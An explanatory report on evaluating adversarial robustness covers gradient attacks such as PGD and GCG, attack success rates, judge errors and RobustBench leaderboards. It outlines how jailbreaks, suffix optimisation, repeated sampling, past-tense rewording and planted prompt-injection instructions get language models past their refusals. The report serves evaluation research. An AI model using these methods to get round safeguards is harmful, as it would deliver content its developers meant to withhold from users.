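# Measuring adversarial robustness: attack success rates and attacker loss over optimisation

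## What a gradient-based attack is and what an evaluation records

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it mostly by attacking a trained model. They search for inputs that make it fail and record how the search went. An image classifier fails when it gives a wrong label, while a language model usually fails when it answers a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

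A classifier may correctly label a photograph "panda" but give another answer for a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first, an example used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples after finding that changes too slight to notice could make a network mislabel every picture they tried. Random noise was much less effective. When they added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the network still labelled 51% correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, found by a search, reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example more broadly as any input designed to make a machine-learning system produce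 an erroneous output, which also covers text.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A gradient-based attack has five parts: a model, a test instance, a set of allowed changes, a loss and a step rule. The attacker leaves the model unchanged but needs access to its internals to compute gradients. The test instance is the one image or prompt under attack.

The attacker may make only the allowed changes to the instance. For images, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε, the perturbation budget. A small change is less natural to define for text, which is why *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attacks on language models, tracks effort instead. Attacks on language models therefore tend to restrict changes to a fixed part of the text, such as 20 tokens (words or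 pieces of words) at the end of a prompt, and allow almost anything there.

The attacker loss ℓ(x) is a number that gets smaller as the model gets closer to failing on input x. The attacker wants the x in S, the set of allowed inputs, that makes ℓ(x) as small as possible. Nobody can try every x in S, so the attack needs a step rule, which is a rule for getting from the current input to a better one.

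For images the standard step rule is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that lowers the loss. One PGD step moves each pixel a small distance α in that direction and then puts any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back at its edge:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign ∇ℓ(xₜ) )

Here Π puts the image back within the allowed range after each step. Mądry and colleagues started 20 such runs from random points around the same image and plotted the loss at every step. The loss levelled off after a few steps, at fairly similar values across the runs.

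PGD cannot be applied directly to text because a token cannot be changed by a small amount. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an alternative, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. At each step, GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist promising single-token replacements. It then runs the model on a random sample of them to compute their true losses and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *Claudini* (2026) compares more than thirty newer methods and still treats GCG as the canonical case.

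A GCG step takes far more computation than a basic PGD step, so equal step counts don't represent equal amounts of computation. Zou and colleagues tried 512 candidates at each of 500 GCG steps, which makes 256,000 model evaluations in one run, whereas a basic PGD step needs a single gradient computation. GCG's loss can also rise between steps, because the published algorithm keeps the best new candidate even if it is worse than the text it replaces.

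The basic loss for language models is the token-forcing loss. The attacker chooses a target response, typically the opening words of a compliant answer, and computes

ℓ(x) = −log p(target | x)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole target after reading x. Because the model produces one token at a time, this is a sum over the target's tokens. With two tokens at probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the target as a whole has probability 0.72 and the loss is about 0.33. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target. A loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

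Papers on images usually have the attacker maximise a loss instead of minimising one. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, this is the classifier's own loss L, commonly minus the log-probability of the correct label. Maximising L is the same as minimising ℓ = −L. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 1%, L rises from 0.01 to 4.6 and ℓ falls from −0.01 to −4.6. Mądry and colleagues use the minimising form when they describe their method as PGD on the negative loss function.

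In the original plots, the curves rise, and networks trained on attacked images finish well below ordinary ones. The conversion flips the plots, so the curves fall and those networks finish above the ordinary ones. In the rest of this report, the attacker always minimises, and a higher final loss means that the attack made less progress.

Some work on images already fits this convention. To find inputs that the network would assign to a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the size of the change plus a loss towards that label. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) minimise the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, which is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. However, the gradient step printed in that paper has a plus sign where a minimising step needs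 a minus.

### One-sided evidence

A successful attack gives the evaluator an input that breaks the model, and anyone with the model can verify it. If the attack fails, the evaluator knows only that one search, with one loss, one step rule and one budget, found no such input, though one may still exist. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defence works only if *no* attack succeeds against it, which no finite list of failed attacks can establish.

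Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk as the classifier's highest loss within each instance's allowed set, averaged over instances. An attack returns one point in that set, and the loss there cannot exceed the highest loss, so the measured risk is at most the true risk. Ordinary test error has no such bias, because the errors of a random sample cancel out on average. The underestimate can be very large. Stronger attacks reduced one defence's accuracy on small colour images from 75% in its original evaluation to less than 10%, and another defence's accuracy on larger photographs from 75% to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its earlier 47%.

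A lower bound on robustness has to come from a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can do more than a given amount of harm. Carlini and colleagues describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes them as giving a lower bound, but on the worst change in the model's output. The two descriptions agree, because a larger worst-case change means less robustness. The paper also reports a wide gap between what attacks find and what certificates can rule out, which is wider still for language models. Most evaluations report only the bound from attacks.

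In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of these defences had survived their inventors' own adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Defences for language models have since failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

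An attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's robustness. The model's gradients may not be useful to the attack even though the model is still vulnerable (gradient masking), or the attack code may be wrong. *AdversariaLLM* corrected how earlier tools split text into tokens, which raised the success of GCG by up to 28% on some models with the same weights, data and attack algorithm. The earlier software faults had made those models look more robust than they were.

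A failed attack on a language model is also weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier, because the attack might have failed even without a defence. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that image attacks could generally break an undefended model completely, while automated attacks on undefended language models typically had success rates well short of 100%.

### The raw record

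An evaluation can record the results of any attack in a table with a row for each test instance and a column for each step. Each cell holds the attacker loss at that step and a flag for whether the attack had succeeded. The success criterion determines the flag. For a classifier, the criterion is a check on the label. For a language model, it is often the verdict of a judge, which is a program or second model that decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance.

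For every step of every run, *AdversariaLLM* stores the judges' scores, the model's outputs, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations, along with the loss if the attack has one. Most other frameworks evaluate only the last candidate, or the best one by some proxy measure, which leaves one data point per run. An evaluator with only that data point cannot find out afterwards when each attack succeeded.

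It is useful to record both the attack success rate, which is the share of instances on which the attack works, and the loss on the target text. Zou and colleagues used the success rate as their primary metric and the loss as a secondary one. When they tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B produce exact strings, two older methods both had a success rate of 0%, but their losses were 2.9 and 2.3, so they had not done equally badly.

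The losses along one row form the loss trajectory of that run. Since the loss can rise as well as fall, evaluators often use the best-so-far loss, the lowest value up to a given step, which never rises. The first-success step is the first column where the flag is yes. If a row has no such column, the run is censored, a term from survival analysis (the statistics of waiting times) meaning that observation stopped before the event happened. If a run of 100 steps ends without success, the evaluator knows only that its first-success step is more than 100.

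*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, applies the same idea to the number of attack strategies tried. It records a waiting time of infinity if none works within the budget, even though the next strategy might have worked.

The evaluator needs to decide before the attack starts whether to stop each run at its first success. Stopping there saves computation but leaves the remaining cells in that run's row empty. The last loss in the row may then be far above the loss the attack would have reached if it had continued.

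### Fixed budget and fixed target

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe two basic ways to get a number from a curve of best-so-far loss against steps in *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms. A fixed-budget comparison uses a vertical line at, say, step 100 to show the best loss each run reached in that many steps. A fixed-target comparison uses a horizontal line at a chosen loss to show how many steps each run needed to reach it. If success is defined as reaching a loss threshold, the horizontal line at that threshold crosses each curve at the first-success step.

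Hansen and colleagues prefer the horizontal line, which fixes a target loss and counts the steps needed to reach it. They argue that "three times as many steps" has a plain meaning, whereas a loss half as large has none in general, because nobody can say in advance how much harder it is to halve the loss. This is a good argument, but they use it to compare algorithms on the same problem, and a robustness evaluation keeps the attack and changes the model. Step counts are still fairly comparable across models, provided that a step means the same thing on both. However, a censored run never reaches the horizontal line, so it gives only a lower limit on the number of steps needed. Fixed budgets are simpler to run, and *Claudini* compares all its methods that way, with the same amount of computation for each.

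The choice can matter a good deal. In an invented example, an evaluator attacks two language models, A and B, on the same five prompts, running each attack for the full 100 steps. An attack succeeds when the token-forcing loss drops below 0.5, which means the model gives the target response a probability above about 61%.

| Prompt | A: first-success step | A: final best loss | B: first-success step | B: final best loss |
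|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 |
| 4 | never | 3.0 | 90 | 0.4 |
| 5 | never | 4.0 | never | 0.6 |

"Never" here means not within 100 steps, so A has two censored runs and B has one. The failed attack on B, on prompt 5, ended with the target at a probability of about 55%, just short of success, while the two failed attacks on A ended at about 5% and 2%. The attack on A either succeeded within 20 steps or ended far from success, whereas the attack on B was slow but succeeded on every prompt except one. It is therefore unclear which model is more robust.

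## Attack success rate at a fixed budget

Researchers usually settle a comparison like the one between models A and B by counting successes. The attack success rate (ASR) always refers to a stated budget:

ASR = instances with a success within the budget / all instances tested

With a budget of 100 steps, the attack succeeds on three of the five prompts against A (an ASR of 60%) and on four against B (80%), so A looks more robust. With a budget of 50 steps, B looks more robust. Its ASR is 0%, because the first success against it came at step 60, while A's is still 60%, because all the successes against it came within 20 steps.

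The choice of success threshold can also reverse the ranking. The evaluator chose a loss of 0.5 but could just as well have chosen 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 74% for the target response, or 0.7, which corresponds to about 50%.

| Budget | Loss threshold | ASR against A | ASR against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 50 steps | 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 100 steps | 0.3 | 60% | 0% |
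| 100 steps | 0.7 | 60% | 100% |

The attack success rate on A is 60% at any loss threshold between 0.2 and 3, because every attack on A ended with a loss of either 0.2 or less, or 3 or more. The attacks on B all ended with losses between 0.4 and 0.6, so raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the success rate on B from 0% to 100%.

An ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows which instances are in the denominator, what counts as an attempt, what counts as success and when the attack stops. Papers often leave some of this out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of jailbreaks (attacks that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse) and found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often didn't include the ASR calculation.

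### Which cases are in the denominator

The simplest denominator for the attack success rate is the number of instances the evaluator chose before the attack began. Some evaluators count attempts instead, and some exclude cases where the model gave no answer.

Excluding empty replies can change attack success rates considerably. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. In one attack, a second language model searched a tree of rewritten prompts. This attack succeeded on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.02% against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. However, the models sometimes returned an empty reply, which can never count as harmful, and Fable 5 did so far more often than the others. Among requests that received a non-empty reply, the rates were 10.13%, 9.74% and 12.07%,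 which reduced the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4.

Both denominators are defensible. Someone who wants to know how often an attacker obtains harmful material should keep the empty replies, because silence protects as well as a refusal does. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves once it engages should drop them, but then the models are no longer facing the same test, since each has answered a different set of prompts. (Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so comparisons with that model are less clean.)

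Counting attempts instead of instances changes the figure even more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave by planting instructions in material that the agents read. It gives Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, an ASR of 0.5%, which is the share of about 12,000 chats that ended in a successful attack. But competitors got the model to produce 13 of the 37 target behaviours (35.1%) at least once. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of chats and produced all 37 behaviours.

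### What counts as an attempt

The budget of a gradient-based attack is usually measured in steps, but an attack on a language model also has a second budget, the number of responses the judge assesses. In the usual evaluation of GCG, the attack runs for hundreds of steps, the model gives one response to the final text, and the judge assesses that response. Other attacks collect many responses to each request and succeed if any of them passes.

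If each attempt on an instance succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has an independent probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 392. The attack itself does not improve with more attempts, and each one still has a 1% chance of success.

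Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks, Generation Exploitation and GCG, on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The comparison, by Generation Exploitation's inventors, reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, 392 in all, and succeeded if the response that a scoring model picked out was harmful. GCG got a single response at the end of 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also judge responses to 392 of the intermediate texts that GCG produces during those steps.

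Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much an attacker gains by repeating a request. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per request, to a baseline in which the model answered the plain request once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline's success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but much of the methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from the extra attempts.

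The formula holds for a single instance but not for an average across instances. Suppose two of ten prompts always succeed and the other eight never do. The ASR is then 20% with either one attempt or 49. If instead each of the ten prompts succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR is still 20% with one attempt but almost 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they made Llama 2's output more random. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings, but the rate over 49 attempts rose because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

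For this reason, the number of attempts can change how attacks rank. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR@N for the attack success rate when each request gets N attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower ASR@1 than another but a higher ASR@15.

Rankings of models under GCG can also change with the number of responses sampled. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 100 harmful requests, then sampled responses to the texts it had found. With one response per request, the ASR was 20% against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request to the same texts, it was 87% against Gemma and 79% against Llama.

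Trying several versions of an attack also gives it more attempts. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine configurations of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, against the open model Mistral-7B. The best configuration had an ASR of 69%, while the average over all nine was 39.7%. The configurations did not all succeed on the same prompts, and at least one succeeded on 88% of prompts. Reporting only the 69% therefore overstates how well a typical configuration does and understates how well an attacker could do by trying all nine. GCG also has settings that can be varied, such as the length of the added text and the random seed.

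### What counts as success

Success is easy to check for an image classifier, but two judges of a language model's responses can disagree widely about the same attack.

The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on the evaluator's list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless to the attacker.

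Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG ten times on each prompt and compared two ways of judging the responses. They checked for refusal phrases, which they call prefix-based evaluation, and they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the response was harmful. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the ASR against Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o. Against Llama 3.2 1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%. The phrase check did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the listed phrases even when it does not comply. The ASR against that model was 4.0% by GPT-4o.

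Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a phrase check, because its error varies with the prompts and the attack. On a second set of prompts, which asked for harmful code, Tan and colleagues found a gap of 17 points for the Llama model instead of 29. They also tested a version of GCG with more randomness in its search. It scored 73.6% on the phrase check, compared with 68.7% for the original, but the difference under GPT-4o's grading was within the margin of error.

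Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, made a broader comparison. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 AdvBench requests, which gives 150 cases per attack, and applied three judges. One was keyword matching and another was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The strictest in principle was the language model Qwen3-30B, following the scoring instructions of an existing benchmark called StrongREJECT. Under those instructions a refusal scores zero. Any other response gets a rating s from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and a rating c from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, and the two combine into

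score = (s + c − 2) / 8

A score above 0.5 counts as success, so two ratings of 3 fall just short while a 3 and a 4 pass.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
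| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the lowest under Qwen3-30B. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. GCG and DeepInception tied under keyword matching, but the other two judges ranked them in opposite orders. The judges therefore differ in more than strictness, which would shift all the rates in the same direction.

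The last column may be wrong. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's judgements of these responses against human labels, and Nguyen and colleagues have not yet verified that their code rescaled the ratings according to the published formula. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first when the same model judged the responses. But the translated-back requests are clearly not successes, so keyword matching is wrong in that case.

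Human labels suggest that more sophisticated judges also make many mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, drawn from five kinds of attack, including GCG. People rated only 1,437 of them as harmful. Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, did little better than chance. This sample is harder than average because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly marked as safe. But an ASR counts the responses that a judge marks as harmful, so mistakes among those responses inflate it. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed, the attack with the highest ASR in one comparison fell to the lowest.

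When several judges vote, someone has to decide how many votes make a success. Franco used five judges from different companies and required four to agree. Over the two attacks that all three models faced, this gave an ASR of 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Requiring only one vote would have raised the rates to 10.39% and 9.91%, making Opus 4.8 the weaker of the two. Moving the loss threshold had the same effect in the example of A and B. Fable 5 had the lowest rate whatever the number of votes required, so that part of the ranking is more reliable.

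### More attempts mean more judging errors

The effect of a judge's errors also depends on the number of attempts. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks is very accurate on single responses. But Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if it judges 50 harmless responses to each request, and its errors are independent, it will report a success on 39.5% of requests even though the attack never worked.

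Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this could matter by asking Llama 2 7B for 100 responses to each of 50 plain AdvBench requests, without changing a word and at the default randomness setting of a common program for running models. When asked only once, the model had refused every request, and its ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some of the responses judged successful were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

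One of the researchers also read the responses and estimated, without written criteria, that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. Although this check was informal, the estimate is close to the figure from Qwen3-30B and well above zero, so the increase probably isn't all judging error. A model can refuse a request once and still answer it on a later try.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when they changed how many attempts each attack got and kept Qwen3-30B as the judge. DeepInception originally produced one response per request and succeeded on 32%, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. DeepInception's rate rose to 66% when it got five responses per request, and the rewording attack's rate fell to 16% when it got a single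 search of up to five rounds.

Both attacks could now produce at most five responses, but they still used unequal amounts of computation because the rewording attack calls the model to rewrite the request and check for refusals. It had also lost four of its five starting points, which may have hurt it more than the lower response limit did. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so they don't claim that the exact differences would replicate. But the result is a good reason to distrust any ranking of attacks based on a single arrangement of attempts.

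### When the attack stops

An ASR reported at a fixed budget can be low simply because the evaluator ran out of money and some runs stopped early. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions for AI agents, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average but in only 3.2% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the runs against that model hit a spending limit before finishing, and the paper warns readers not to take the figure as a sign of robustness.

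Stopping each run at its first success does not change the ASR if the same criterion decides both when to stop and what to count, but it can if the criteria differ. For example, keyword matching might end a run at step 10 on a response that neither refuses nor helps. A stricter judge would later mark the run as a failure, although the attack might have produced a harmful response at step 40. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts on each request instead of stopping at the first. It found that, for attacks that sample many responses, a single positive verdict was weak evidence that the model had failed.

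ASR also depends on whether the evaluator checks every step or only the last. GCG's loss can rise from one step to the next, so a run may produce a successful text and still end on an unsuccessful one. Counting success at any step gives an ASR at least as high as counting only the final text.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate. It is calculated from a particular set of requests, responses and verdicts, but people use it to draw conclusions about something wider, such as how likely a certain kind of attacker is to get a certain kind of harmful response. The researchers argue that two ASRs can be validly compared if they meet two conditions.

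The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities would be worth comparing even if we knew them exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares survival after three years on one treatment with survival after two years on another. More patients would make both figures more precise without making the comparison any better. The test of Generation Exploitation against GCG lacks conceptual coherence because it compares the chance of at least one success in 392 responses with the chance of success in a single response.

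The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the ASR measures the probability it is supposed to measure. A poor choice of requests can undermine this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 "harmful" requests in the study of 17 jailbreak methods were ones no company would object to, such as a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. In the category of political activities, they judged that only one request in ten clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high ASR on such requests is very weak evidence about safety, since a model that answers them may be doing nothing wrong.

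The judge is another threat, even if the evaluator uses the same one throughout. Let α be the true success rate for one response per request, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected result is then

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models with the same true ASR of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, the measured ASR is 46%. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second, the measured ASR is 60%. The second model appears 14 points worse, even though the two are equally robust. This can happen in practice because models have different styles. The developers of one attack noted that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely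 happened with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack. This is good advice but takes a lot of work, because someone has to label responses by hand for every combination. Evaluators also need confidence intervals, because neither condition accounts for chance variation between samples.

### Floor and ceiling effects

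If two models both have an ASR of 0%, the metric doesn't show which would fail first under a stronger attack, even if it was measured perfectly. This is a floor effect, and the same problem at 100% is a ceiling effect. With a threshold of 0.3, model B in the example has an ASR of 0% although its losses ended between 0.4 and 0.6, and so would a model on which every loss stayed at 4.

Real evaluations contain many such ties. Under Qwen3-30B, three of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Llama 2 had an ASR of exactly 0%, so nobody could detect an improvement to the model on those attacks. The persuasion attack succeeded on every request against Vicuna. In the prompt-injection competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 tied at 37 of 37 behaviours.

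Two models with ASRs near zero at a small budget can differ greatly at a larger one. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against two protected models, a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B and a Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence. With one response per request, the ASR was 4% on the first and 2% on the second, a difference of two requests out of 100. With 50 responses per request, it was 52% on the first and 11% on the second.

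Judging errors narrow the range of measured ASRs. By the formula above, the expected measured ASR can't fall below the FPR or rise above the TPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, every model would score between 30% and 90%, and a true difference of 10 points would show up as 6.

The usual remedy is to change the budget or the requests until the rates are in the middle of the range. This separates the models, but only for the new budget or requests. In the example, raising the budget from 50 steps to 100 moves B's attack success rate away from zero, but also reverses the ranking of A and B.

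### Why researchers still count successes, and what they could count instead

Although ASR can go wrong in many ways, it remains the standard measure, mainly because it counts the event that people care about. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether users will be able to get harmful answers from it, and it can't learn that from a loss of 0.4 on some target text. Other people can also inspect the input and response behind each success and challenge the verdict. Finally, ASR works for any attack, including one by a person with no access to the model's gradients, whereas loss can only be used to compare attacks that have a loss in common.

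Schwinn and colleagues agree that attack success matters but argue that research on language models has tried to measure it too soon. A typical evaluation gathers many kinds of harmful request, optimises a stand-in objective such as the probability of a compliant opening, and then uses a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded. Each stage adds unknown errors, and a new version of a commercial judge can by itself change the measured success rate. They want more studies of simpler problems in which success is easy to verify.

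They suggest using narrow sets of requests, such as explicit instructions to use slurs, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general. They also suggest scoring an attack directly on the objective it optimises, such as the probability of a fixed, harmless target text, which removes the need for a judge.

One interesting proposal is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to get the key must have been too weak. A failed attack on an ordinary model doesn't show this, because there may have been no successful input to find.

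Schwinn and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Real attackers face whole systems with input and output filters, which may have little in common with a model that guards a key. Simple tests can also miss simple attacks. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most of the leading models of the time, which automated attacks had not revealed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore offer the simpler objectives as an addition to ASR, not a replacement. The objectives seem well suited to comparing how well two attack algorithms search. They are much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, which still requires someone to decide what counts as harm.

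## Robust accuracy and perturbation size in image classifiers

Evaluators of image classifiers don't need a judge, but they have to choose the perturbation budget ε. That choice can reverse the ranking of two models, just as the choice of step count and loss threshold did for models A and B.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define in *RobustBench* as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. An attack can miss changes that would fool the classifier, so the measured figure is only an upper bound.

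### Why 8/255

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images for testing. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to change every colour value by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. This budget limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value.

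The perturbation budget of 8/255 has no special mathematical significance. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to that size, and researchers kept the same budget for most later defences, presumably because they wanted to compare results. Croce and colleagues then adopted it for their leaderboard. They say researchers chose such budgets to be small enough that the true label should stay the same, but 6/255 or 10/255 would probably meet that condition too.

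The customary perturbation size varies by dataset. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, while work on handwritten digits often allows 0.3, or about 77/255. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A classifier could resist them and still fail when someone rotates the picture or shifts its colours.

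### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Even at the same ε, results were not comparable when each team chose and tuned its own attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

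Combining attacks helps because they succeed on different images. One defence from 2019 had robust accuracies of 59%, 34%, 31% and 64% under the four attacks separately, but 29% under all four together, compared with the 58.6% its inventors had reported.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which had taken far more computation. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

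RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. Its organisers run AutoAttack themselves on every model, using the same ε for all models on a given dataset (a few older CIFAR-10 entries use 7.9/255). They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure and ranks the model by it.

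In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a standard accuracy, without any attack, of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its developers had trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images. The attack success rate against this model is 26.3% when calculated over all images, but 21.3% when calculated over only those it labelled correctly before the attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues was in 79th place, and an ordinary network was last, with a robust accuracy of zero. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

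The newest entries at the top of the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024. The list also shows that a standard attack can overstate a model's robustness. The second-place model, which uses a method called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it reduced its score to 73.10%. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, which moved it from fifth place to sixteenth.

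### What changes when the attacks or images change

AutoAttack uses many model queries, and most of them may be unnecessary for ordinary models. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, ran parts of it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one highly ranked model, the two versions of PGD succeeded on 32.2% of images with about 1,440 queries per image. The full set of four attacks had the same success rate but used about 6,680 queries per image. But on a model with gradient masking, the attack that uses no gradients raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator who drops this attack to save time needs another way to detect masking.

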